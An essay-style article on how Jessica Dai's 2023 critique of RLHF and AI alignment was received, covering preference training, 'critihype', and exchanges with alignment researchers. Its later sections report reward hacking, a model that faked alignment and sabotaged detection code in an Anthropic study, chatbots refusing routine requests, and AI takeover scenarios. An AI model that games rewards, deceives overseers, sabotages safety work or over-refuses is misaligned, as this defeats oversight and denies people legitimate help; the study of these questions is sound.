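# The reception of Jessica Dai's essay "The Artificiality of Alignment"

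## What the essay argued and where it was read

*The Artificiality of Alignment* is a 2023 essay by Jessica Dai about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals or values people intend. Dai was then a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. She argued that the alignment work of OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, was much better suited to building products than to preventing catastrophe. She was referring to existential risk, or x-risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

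The essay first appeared in Reboot, a volunteer-run publication on technology and society that Dai and Jasmine Sun founded in 2020. Reboot published it sometime between July 2023, when Meta released the Llama 2 model that Dai discusses in a footnote, and early October. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI founded by researchers at Stanford's AI laboratory, republished it on 7 October 2023.

By then, talk of AI catastrophe had spread from specialist forums to newspapers and governments. An open letter in March, which Moore and Gottlieb quote in *Alignment*, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By August, Britain was preparing an AI safety summit, and Pam (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, was sharing an article from The Conversation that argued, much as Dai does, that the alignment framing misses concrete problems such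 as bias and misuse.

### Who aligns, and for whom

Dai begins by asking who "we" are in a definition of alignment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the New York Times in an April 2023 interview. Bostrom had described alignment as ensuring that the AI systems "we build" do what the people building them want to achieve. Dai answers that "we" are private companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had named superintelligence as one of its goals and had given two reasons for building something it considered dangerous: the result would be a much better world, and stopping the technology would be risky and difficult. Dai interprets both reasons as financial. In her reading, the first means that the technology will make OpenAI a lot of money, and the second means that somebody will make a lot of money from it, so it might as well be OpenAI.

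She immediately calls that reading cynical and backs away from it. The people at OpenAI may be quite sincere, she argues, but an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members and will always include revenue. Revenue therefore shapes the company's decisions on governance, products and technology, even where it does not fully determine them. Dai calls this standing aim the "financial sidequest".

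Dai's evidence here is thin, though probably enough for such a modest claim. She cites an interview, no longer online, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focused on commercial plans. She also cites OpenAI's page of customer stories, Anthropic's product page, and Anthropic's funding rounds of hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies' unusual legal structures do not reassure her. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only its stockholders can sue it for neglecting the public benefit. OpenAI capped its investors' profits at 100 times their investment. This shows that the two companies sell products, which neither would deny. Whether selling them has distorted the research is a separate question, which Dai addresses by turning to the research methods.

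### How preference training works

The methods are based on a narrow definition of alignment. Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, introduced the term "intent alignment" in 2018 to describe an AI that is trying to do what a given human wants it to do. Dai observes that this definition makes the problem far more tractable, since engineers can at least start working on it. But it doesn't account for humans who want something harmful, or for whole societies, which have no single, known and uncontested intent to align with.

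Two training methods dominated in 2023. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for ChatGPT, and Anthropic used Constitutional AI, also known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), for Claude. In Dai's account they share most of their steps:

1. Developers begin with a powerful base model that has already learned from a large body of text. It can answer questions successfully, and it may also produce obscenities while doing so.
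2. The base model writes two answers to the same question, and a judge picks the better one. In RLHF the judge is a person. In Constitutional AI the judge is an AI that applies written principles.
3. Developers train a second model, the preference model, on a large number of these choices. It learns to predict which of two answers the judge would pick.
4. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers do better by the preference model's standard.

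"Better" in the second step means more helpful, harmless and honest. The field abbreviates these three target values to HHH, and IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* traces them to Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's academic papers used "truthfulness" instead of "honesty". Dai adds that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its commercial product followed the same method.

A small example, which is not Dai's, makes the third and fourth steps concrete. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job and start a business. Answer A is encouraging and answer B is blunt about the odds. Of the people who rate the pair, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. The standard formula for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a score r and the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

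P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Setting the left side to 0.6 and solving gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. So far the disagreement among the raters is still visible, because a 99-to-1 split would have produced a gap of about 4.6. It disappears in the fourth step. If the chatbot gives answer A with probability p, its average score is r_B + 0.41p, and that is highest when p = 1. It would be highest at p = 1 for the 99-to-1 split as well. Nothing in the score depends on who is asking, so the 40% who wanted bluntness get encouragement along with everyone else. (Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, so B may survive as an occasional answer. The tilt towards A is still the same for every user.)

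Dai describes the result as "something like a fuzzy average" of how people interpret the chosen values. With only two answers it is cruder than an average, since the majority's answer wins. She is more careful when she discusses pairwise comparisons, saying that with enough of them the preference model should converge on a good universal model of preferences, if one exists. She contrasts this with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, where scholars have worked on disagreement at least since Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951.

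People other than critics of the x-risk movement also made this part of her argument. That same summer, the Center for AI Safety told a general audience in *AI Safety Newsletter #18* that RLHF has fundamental limitations, and immediately pointed out that people have different preferences. Dai continued to work on the problem, and ML Anthology lists a 2024 workshop paper by her and Eve Fleisig, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*.

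### Product development in disguise

Dai likens the procedure above to marketing focus groups, which she describes as the original reinforcement learning with human feedback. Her main criticism is that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", without real progress on long-term harms.

Part of Dai's criticism concerns the choice of values. She grants that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty (HHH) are reasonable things to want from a chatbot, but argues that it is easier to name values that make a product generally useful than values that would somehow prevent a catastrophe. As she reads Anthropic's marketing pages, they made HHH Claude's biggest selling point. A company that wants one model to serve every kind of customer also has a reason to restrict the model's behaviour as little as possible. OpenAI had said it planned a small set of base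 rules that users could then customise. Dai compares this with online platforms, where revenue pushes content moderation towards the bare minimum.

Dai's other criticism is that preference training is shallow. The preference model judges text, so training against it rewards text that sounds helpful, harmless and honest (HHH). She argues that the techniques address how to make a chatbot that "sounds good", when the question should have been how to make one that is good. In a footnote, she acknowledges that preference training does change the chatbot's behaviour, but only towards HHH-sounding text, and she blames this for chatbots' wordiness and habit of apologising.

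To support her argument, Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT produced "Mei Ling" and Claude "Mei Chen", and both characters were shy, studious and restless under their parents' expectations. The example shows that polite text can contain a stereotype, but one request to each of two chatbots measures almost nothing. Dai also cites the wording of Claude's published principles, which is better evidence. Under one principle, the AI judge picks the response that "indicates" its goals are aligned with human wellbeing, and under another, the response that "implies" it desires only the good of humanity. A model with no such goals could satisfy both principles by producing the right sentences.

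From this Dai cautiously infers that commercial interests may have shaped the field. She finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the major directions of alignment research suit the building of better products. This is a suspicion about motive and selection, and she allows that one technique could serve both alignment and product development. The phrase "major alignment research directions" also covers more than she has examined. In another footnote she sets aside interpretability (the study of how models work inside), robustness (good performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and monitoring as technically different from work on values. Her case is about preference training, the part of the field closest to the product, and extending it to the rest would require further evidence.

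### Critihype and the handing over of decisions

The last third of the essay turns from training methods to the public argument about extinction. Dai calls that argument "critihype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology by accepting its makers' claims about its power. Warnings that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone also suggest that it may soon be able to run a company or advise a government. On her cynical reading, Altman's international tour to discuss AI policy was an advertisement for using AI that also benefited other companies trying to sell superintelligence, including Anthropic.

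Dai ties this to how a catastrophe could happen. X-risk researchers suggest that an AI system might keep acquiring resources, satisfy the letter of its goal by a harmful shortcut, or deceive its overseers. Dai replies that talk of raw capability hides what every such scenario requires, which is that people first decide to leave consequential decisions to algorithms or to give AI systems direct access to the power grid, utilities and computing resources. In all of the scenarios, she writes, "we have decided to abdicate responsibility to an algorithm". She argues that the speculation then becomes self-fulfilling, because it encourages the trust in machines on which the disaster depends.

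Dai makes two independent claims here. She says that talk of powerful AI encourages people to rely on it, an empirical claim about publicity for which she offers no data. She also says that catastrophe requires a prior human decision to hand over control. Because this claim covers every possible route to disaster, a single convincing counterexample would refute it. Her argument about products needs neither claim. Preference training could be product work in disguise even if an AI system could seize control without anyone's permission, and several readers accepted Dai's worry about the companies while rejecting her account of how catastrophe would happen.

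Dai argues that if the danger lies in delegating decisions badly, we should learn from people who have already studied and fought over such delegation. She cites criminal justice, where an algorithm may reduce the jail population but leave racial disparities untouched, and medicine, where better predictions help only if a hospital is organised to use them. She names political science, history, sociology and Black studies among the fields that can inform valid governance, and credits activist groups with long experience of changing institutions. The essay ends by warning that people worried about catastrophe cannot rely on those who stand to gain most from AI's widespread use.

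Dai still concedes a lot. She does not ask OpenAI or Anthropic to stop. She says alignment research is hard and worth doing, thinks most people at OpenAI are genuinely interested in it, and accepts that its methods may help with concrete harms. She also acknowledges that many people concerned about x-risk strongly criticise the two companies and share her worry about their focus on products, and a footnote links to a LessWrong post that makes her point about surface and capability. She says the companies may manage both tasks, but finds it quite plausible, given their incentives, that they won't.

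### Where the essay went

Dai thanks seven people for shaping the essay before publication, namely Deb Raji, Ben Recht, Paula Gradu, Alex Pan, Holly Jackson, Kevin Black and Ashwin Ramaswami, who sat on Reboot's editorial board. Raji is known for her work on holding the makers of algorithms to account, and Recht is a professor of machine learning at Berkeley. In 2025 they and Gradu wrote a paper with Dai, which appears in ML Anthology, on using individual reports to identify systemic harms. As an undergraduate at Brown University, Dai had told the ACMI Lab, a machine-learning research group, that her research centred mainly on algorithmic fairness. The essay therefore had ties to the research community that deals with discrimination, accountability and present harms. The Gradient's reprint has the same text and footnotes but omits the thanks and the note about Dai.

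The fullest response is the thread of about sixteen comments under the original at Reboot, including three brief replies from Dai. One commenter had trained in psychotherapy and had no technical background, another had helped write a paper critical of RLHF, and a third was "EA-aligned", meaning sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that has done much to fund and promote work on x-risk. The tone is friendly, even where commenters tell Dai that she left out the main argument for worrying about rogue AI.

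Doug Belshaw, who writes about technology and education, recommended the Reboot version on his blog. In *AIs and alignment with human values* he called it "a fantastic article" and singled out the point about choosing to outsource decisions. His excerpts run from the question of who "we" are, through the lobbying and the published principles, to the passage on abdicating responsibility. They leave out the account of preference training. Belshaw went further than Dai by claiming that people who fear AI are "actually advocating" a world that leaves everything to algorithms, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts imagined a world with everything on the blockchain. Dai had said only that talk about AI fears helps bring such a world about, which is easier to defend.

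About twelve hours after The Gradient reprinted the essay, a user shared it as a linkpost (a post that points to a page elsewhere) on LessWrong, an x-risk community forum where many ideas about AI risk first circulated. The heading gave the title correctly, but the introduction called the essay "The Artificiality of Intelligence". The poster presented it as an interesting perspective from AI ethics and fairness. That reasonably describes Dai's background, but it is an odd label for an essay whose middle is about the mechanics of RLHF.

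The poster then quoted the essay at length, but left out passages, and these cuts matter more than the wrong title. The excerpts included Dai's remark that the interest of OpenAI's staff is genuine. They omitted the passage where she says she does not want alignment research to stop, and the one where she says many x-risk researchers share her concern about products. They also omitted her explanation of intent alignment and her step-by-step account of training. A LessWrong reader who read only the excerpts would have seen a more hostile essay than Dai wrote, and would have missed the sentences that acknowledged critics like themselves.

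Few people seem to have closely read even that much. On GreaterWrong (2023), a mirror of LessWrong, the linkpost has 12 points and one comment. A technical post from the evening before has 137 points, and a post two days later announcing new leadership at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest existential-risk organisations, has 222. The comment disputes the claim about handing over decisions, which the poster had quoted in full.

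At least one academic paper cites the essay. A summary site has a bullet-point digest, *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), which condenses Dai's text without responding to it. Searches for the title turn up no Hacker News thread, social media discussion, reply in another newsletter or course syllabus. These searches would miss anyone who discussed the essay without naming it, and Dai had invited responses by Twitter and email as well as in the comments, so some of the conversation may not have been found.

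## The case made by AI ethics and fairness readers

Researchers in AI ethics and fairness, the community Dai came from, had the most reason to welcome her essay. They argue that a company that trains a chatbot on people's preferences chooses the values, hires the raters and decides how to resolve their disagreements. It then describes the product as aligned with human values, although most humans had no say. When the same company warns that AI could end the world, officials and journalists have a reason to take their questions to that company.

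In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai explains how alarm about AI gives experts authority. If the danger is almost unlimited, any attempt at safety deserves applause, because anything is better than nothing. If alignment is exceptionally hard, the public should trust the experts to handle it. Dai adds that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. When companies help write the rules, she sees a clear path to regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

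Her complaint about averaging can be stated more exactly. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites earlier research showing that RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose five raters compare three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the model learns to prefer B, even though most of the raters prefer A. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. Whoever chose to include C therefore changed the result, even though no rater ranked it first.

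### Values in the alignment literature

The essay has few public supporters. Besides Belshaw's post and the friendly comments at Reboot, there is one known academic citation, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Three of its six authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, and the others at UCLA, Trinity College Dublin and the OECD. The paper quotes Dai's sentence about alignment work becoming "product development in disguise" (dating it 2025) as a critique of the profit motive. It cites her again when warning that doing something is not always better than doing nothing, since relying too heavily on one discipline's methods can make matters worse.

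Their own study examines what alignment researchers mean by "values". They started from four highly cited papers on preference training and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators scored each paper on a 13-question rubric, including whether the paper defines value and whether it identifies whose values it means. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between annotators of about 85%, though the rates they list for individual questions average only about 70%.

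| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Names no specific group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected from chance alone and 1 is perfect agreement. It tends to be low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, so the raw agreement rates matter too.

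The sampling explains some of these results. A search that starts from four papers on preference training will mostly find papers that work with preferences, so the 82% was almost inevitable. The lack of definitions is more damaging to the field, but the annotators agreed on it least of the four findings. The nearest figure on whether researchers consulted people is that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters. Smart and colleagues also write that 77% of the papers with human raters left the number out. These figures conflict, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, more than the whole sample.

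The study doesn't test the claim it borrows from Dai either. Its rubric has no question about who employed the researchers or funded the work, so the results can't show whether companies neglect values more than universities do.

Some of the passages that Smart and colleagues collected are more telling than the percentages. In a 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, OpenAI researchers concede that their procedure fits the model to a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". In a 2023 paper on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, OpenAI researchers assume that aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe doesn't require settling the philosophy of human values first. That assumption is reasonable for someone trying to stop a rogue system, since almost any decent person's values would rule out extinction. It is a much weaker defence of what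 Dai was criticising, a chatbot that advises millions of people.

Calling a model "aligned" also helps to sell it. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI was value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

### When the three values conflict

In the comments at Reboot, the reader with a background in psychotherapy asked what happens when an answer can't be helpful, harmless and honest at once. The reader added that perhaps it shouldn't be all three, because honesty sometimes isn't helpful, and also objected to any one technology company deciding what the three words mean.

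Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) develop this objection at length in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, which is not a reply to Dai. They begin with an admission by Anthropic's researchers that they had not tried to define "helpful" and "harmless" and had mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. That leaves crowdworkers to resolve conflicts between the two goals. An assistant that always helps will help with harmful requests, while one that avoids every risk of harm may refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task, or to tell a story about a trans person. Refusing to tell that story can itself do harm by treating the subject as suspect.

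Honesty suffers as well. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite experiments in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. These experiments are far better evidence for Dai's complaint about text that merely "sounds good" than her own single request to two chatbots. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also doubt that hiring raters from many countries produces many points of view, because the workers have an incentive to give the ratings they think their mostly American or Western employers want.

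One could reply that every adviser has to trade off these values and that somebody must set the terms. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to find the correct values first. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, considers this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but answers that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but a fair process is easier to agree on than correct values, since people who disagree deeply about values still share courts and elections. The proposal doesn't answer the complaint against the companies, however, because a process that a company designs for its own product is not obviously fair.

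### A quarrel between two communities

Dai wrote during a public quarrel between AI ethics researchers and alignment researchers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), first published in December 2023, catalogued each side's complaints. Ethics researchers complained that the x-risk camp had little evidence for its scenarios, came from a narrow and privileged group, and drew money and attention away from people whom AI was already harming. They also felt belittled, and some had damaged their careers by speaking up. Alignment researchers complained that the ethics camp dismissed catastrophe without sound arguments, and that working only on present harms might be like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. They also objected to insults such as "criti-hype", which was Dai's central term, so many of the people she hoped to persuade took it as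 a sneer.

Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as caricatures. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether a few companies hold too much power, and their answers don't sort neatly into two sets. Both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. They do differ, chiefly over how likely an uncontrollable AI is and how much freedom developers have to choose a different course. The labels fit Dai's own essay badly. She insists, as an ethics researcher would, that catastrophe depends on human choices, but she also makes the alignment researcher's complaint that products do too little to prevent extinction.

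Safety and ethics researchers may still keep apart even if their opinions overlap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed an author as "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if all the matching keywords came from one list, and as "mixed" otherwise. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category, a measure known as homophily.

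That number is hard to interpret because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted those authors' links. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 links between safety authors, those percentages imply about 36 links between the two sides and about 77 between ethics authors, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, stay within one side. The arithmetic works only if every link belongs to one of those three kinds, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they dropped them, the figure describes only the specialists, who are the people least likely to cross over. It is still far above the roughly 50% expected by chance for two groups of these sizes.

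Other results from the same study make the gap look smaller. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, which is fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether researchers read each other's work. The keyword lists blur the boundary between the fields because they count "human feedback" as a safety term, so a fairness researcher who criticises RLHF would score at least partly as a safety researcher.

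### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of existential risk helps AI companies with publicity, regulation, recruitment and investment, whether or not the risk is real. But they support this mostly with journalism and commentary, and none of their evidence measures how much the companies gain.

The effective-altruist commenter at Reboot agreed that critihype was "a real concern". The commenter wrote that if you tell someone at the Pentagon that AI will be powerful and might kill everyone, that person may hear only that AI will be powerful and that the Pentagon should get there first. The commenter believed this worry had made the x-risk movement wary of lobbying governments, and cited OpenAI as an example of caution failing, since concern about x-risk had largely motivated its founding and it might now be making things worse.

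Dai thinks alarm works differently, by encouraging people to trust machines with important decisions. In the commenter's version, the Pentagon official doesn't need to trust the machine, only to fear that a rival will have it. This version is easier to believe, because frightening people about a technology is unlikely to make them trust it.

The best experimental evidence concerns a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. In the two studies that used a five-point scale, the existential risk headlines raised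 belief in AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one study, participants who read them rated the expected impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the next study did not reproduce it.

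This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to the general public, who would worry less about bias or job losses if the argument were right. It doesn't settle the advertising claim, because people could think more highly of the product while worrying as much as before. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited ordinary members of an online survey panel, whereas a company selling superintelligence wants to impress investors, executives and officials.

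The headlines' one consistent effect was to strengthen people's belief in what AI can do. Critihype requires that belief, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes people more willing to buy AI, invest in it or leave decisions to it. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may be less willing to let it run a hospital. A direct test would show people the same headlines and then ask them about these choices. Hoes and Gilardi did ask one group how powerful they thought AI was and how they felt about it, but the main article doesn't report the answers. For now, Dai's claim is a plausible suspicion that nobody has properly tested.

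### Dai's later research

Dai's papers since the essay have followed up its arguments about values and present harms, but not its argument about critihype. Dai and Fleisig (2024) returned to disagreement among raters. They separated predicting how people would judge new answers from deciding what to do when people differ, and argued that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on prediction. They also cautioned against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is hopeless, since the properties a voting rule needs depend on the decision at hand. Dai's 2025 work on the limits of preference data continued the essay's doubts about preference training, and her paper that year with Raji, Recht and Gradu, on individual reports, took up its concern for concrete harms. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined how a chatbot affects its users, based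 on 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support, or becoming attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have flagged the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Reddit users are not typical users, and the timing alone doesn't prove that GPT-4o was the cause. But the posts revealed a problem that usage statistics had made look minor. An industry report put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, while at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release involved emotional engagement.

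## What alignment researchers and effective altruists accepted and rejected

The alignment researchers and effective altruists who responded to Dai tended to agree with her about the companies but disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Only a few responded, all but one in the comment thread at Reboot, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider field thought. But their arguments are specific enough to check against later events.

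### Agreement about the product

One commenter, whom another reader calls Peter, quoted Dai's remark that alignment research happens to suit building better products, and called this "also a big worry of mine". Peter then linked a survey of RLHF's flaws that Peter had helped to write. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides these flaws into tractable problems, which developers could deal with by doing RLHF better, and fundamental ones, which could be fully solved only by a method that is no longer RLHF. For fundamental problems, developers should either avoid RLHF or add other safeguards. Careless mistakes by raters and the difficulty of finding representative raters are tractable. Fundamental problems include people's inability to judge very difficult work and a model's ability to exploit the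 gap between what is good and what people rate as good. Casper, Davies and colleagues concede that the line between the two groups is soft.

Dai replied that she particularly liked the part on representing human values, which lists two fundamental problems. First, it is hard to capture even one person's values in a reward function (the scoring rule a model is trained to maximise), because those values depend on context and change over time. Second, a single function cannot represent a whole society. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and standard methods treat the disagreement as noise.

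They also show that comparisons can mislead even when everyone shares the same values. Suppose raters always score action A at 1. They score action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and score it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training favours A, although B's average score is 4. Dai had complained that companies settle for a fuzzy average of people's views, but in this example averaging the scores would give a better result than comparisons do.

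The survey also calls for research on how RLHF as an alignment strategy relates to RLHF as an engineering tool, which is close to Dai's own question. It makes a narrower point about money, that the cost of good feedback will push companies to cut corners, for instance by taking free data from their users. The survey supports her criticism of RLHF much more than her suspicion about why companies like it.

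Another commenter wrote that the alignment community had worried about disguised product work "from the beginning". The commenter said many people had kept quiet about OpenAI because they didn't want to antagonise the company and lose their influence over it. The commenter also linked a post on "safety-washing", which *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defines as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety a high priority. The term is modelled on greenwashing, such as when hotels asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet but also saved money on laundry. An AI company might choose a convenient theory of safety, or publicise a safety team that has little power. The idea was circulating at least a year before Dai's essay, as the LessWrong post *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) appeared in July 2022.

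The agreement is only partial. Vaintrob also counts it as safety-washing when a company talks about "safety" but means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful, though many fairness researchers consider bias and hateful output central safety questions. Safety-washing implies that somebody is misleading the public, whereas Dai thought most people at OpenAI were sincere.

*What just happened?*, a later account by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes both sincerity and self-deception among alignment researchers. It argues that fear of criticising powerful people stopped the alignment community from defending the boundary between alignment research and ordinary work on making AI more capable. The researcher admits strongly downvoting a post critical of OpenAI, probably out of fear that the community would alienate the company. The account also gives a better example of product development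 presented as alignment research than any in Dai's essay. The WebGPT project, which let OpenAI's models browse the internet, became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. It had attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, partly through the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

This account is one participant's memory, written to support an accusation. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, also disputes that the method mattered much to ChatGPT's success. But the account comes from someone who kept silent, and it confirms what the commenter told Dai about silence.

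### Catastrophe without permission

Peter objected mainly to Dai's claim that every catastrophe requires a decision to hand responsibility to an algorithm. People who worry about rogue AI fear a system that breaks out without anyone intentionally giving it power. Peter didn't say how likely this was, only that Dai had left it out. Peter gave the example of a developer who turns a future "GPT-7" into an autonomous agent and connects it to the internet. OpenAI would have sold the model only for drafting emails and code, and society would not have delegated anything significant to it.

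Dai answered that she hadn't wanted to get into AI agency and motivation. She had always struggled to imagine how this pathway would work and found it "the least substantiated". She suggested that somebody must have given the system instructions at some point.

After going back to the literature, Peter partly agreed with Dai that writers on x-risk often imagine people giving power to AI before it does any harm. But he argued that even well-meant instructions can lead to harm when the system's goals have drifted from what people intended. It may pursue a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal), or seek resources because they help with almost any goal. If it also deceives people, they may trust it with power that it later uses against them. This answers Dai's question about instructions, but it still involves the handover of power that she had said was necessary.

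Others in the thread defended the version of the argument in which humans don't hand over control to AI. One cited the thought experiment of an AI that takes over the world to make more paperclips, even though its owners had confined it to a narrow task. Another commenter objected that GPT-4 "doesn't want anything" and that nobody needs to give its successors a will. Someone replied that people can and will turn language models into agents. People have since done so. Anthropic, for example, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

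The only comment under the LessWrong linkpost was much blunter and called her claim simply wrong. It argued that a sufficiently capable AI takes over "on its own just fine", without anybody's trust or consent. On this view, the danger depends on the chance that some team builds such a system on any given day, not on how widely people use AI.

If the daily chance of catastrophe were a constant 1 in 2,000, an invented figure, the chance of catastrophe within five years would be 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,826, or about 60%. Keeping algorithms out of courts and hospitals would not lower that chance, but stopping some of the teams would. The commenter expected humanity to lose control within five years of October 2023, a period that has not yet ended. However, the commenter, who received no replies, did not explain how the system would get from a data centre to control of the world, the step that Dai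 said she couldn't picture.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as handing over control. If building and running a machine is enough, Dai is right by definition, but then her claim is not very informative. She meant the stronger claim that catastrophe requires a society in which people routinely trust algorithms with consequential decisions. Peter's careless developer would be a counterexample to that claim if the AI, once running, could cause a catastrophe by itself.

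Evidence on reward hacking bears on the first half of that story, in which goals go wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained to grasp an object by rating flat images of its movements. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer instead, because the raters couldn't tell this from grasping.

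Anthropic researchers later found that learning such cheating can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary RLHF, it behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

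Nobody had told the model to sabotage anything, so the experiment is a good answer to Dai's question about instructions. It also supports her complaint that preference training makes a chatbot sound good without making it good. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because the researchers supplied the hints, picked the vulnerable tasks and gave the model its tools, and they didn't test whether it could seize resources from people trying to stop it.

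When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. *Alignment will happen by default* also treats this as a reason for optimism, adding that models admit to hacking when asked and that nobody has ever observed one scheming to take over the world. Today's models may not be clever enough to try, but the post answers that they aren't clever enough to keep such plans out of their written reasoning either. That answer is reassuring only while models lack this ability.

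Dai was too quick to doubt that well-meant instructions could produce a hostile system. But people still disagree about whether such a system could take over without people first giving it a great deal of access, and it was reasonable for her to ask how that would happen.

### Who decides to delegate

The effective-altruist commenter accepted more of the essay than Peter did. This reader was wary of OpenAI's and Anthropic's alignment strategies, though unsure that they were wrong, and agreed that avoiding catastrophe would take many decisions across society not to deploy AI dangerously. But the commenter objected to the word "we", because Dai seemed to treat human responsibility as the default, which people would have to decide to give up. The commenter argued that if AI can do many jobs cheaply, any organisation that automates them gains an advantage and its rivals have to follow, so no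 unified "we" ever makes the decision. The objection was awkward for Dai because *The Artificiality of Alignment* begins by asking who Nick Bostrom's "we" were.

An example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the objection. Suppose two firms each earn 10 while people check their AI systems' decisions. If only one firm drops the checks, it earns 15 and its rival earns 4. If both drop them, each earns 7. Each firm earns more by dropping the checks whatever its rival does (15 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 4), so both choose to drop them and end up worse off, a result neither would have chosen.

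The commenter thought the value of discussing x-risk depended on how hard it is to keep humans responsible. If it is fairly easy, such talk may do more harm than good by hyping the technology, but if it is extremely hard, people need to discuss advanced AI beforehand to keep control at the crucial moments. The commenter thought the disagreement with Dai was probably mostly about how fast and how far AI would advance.

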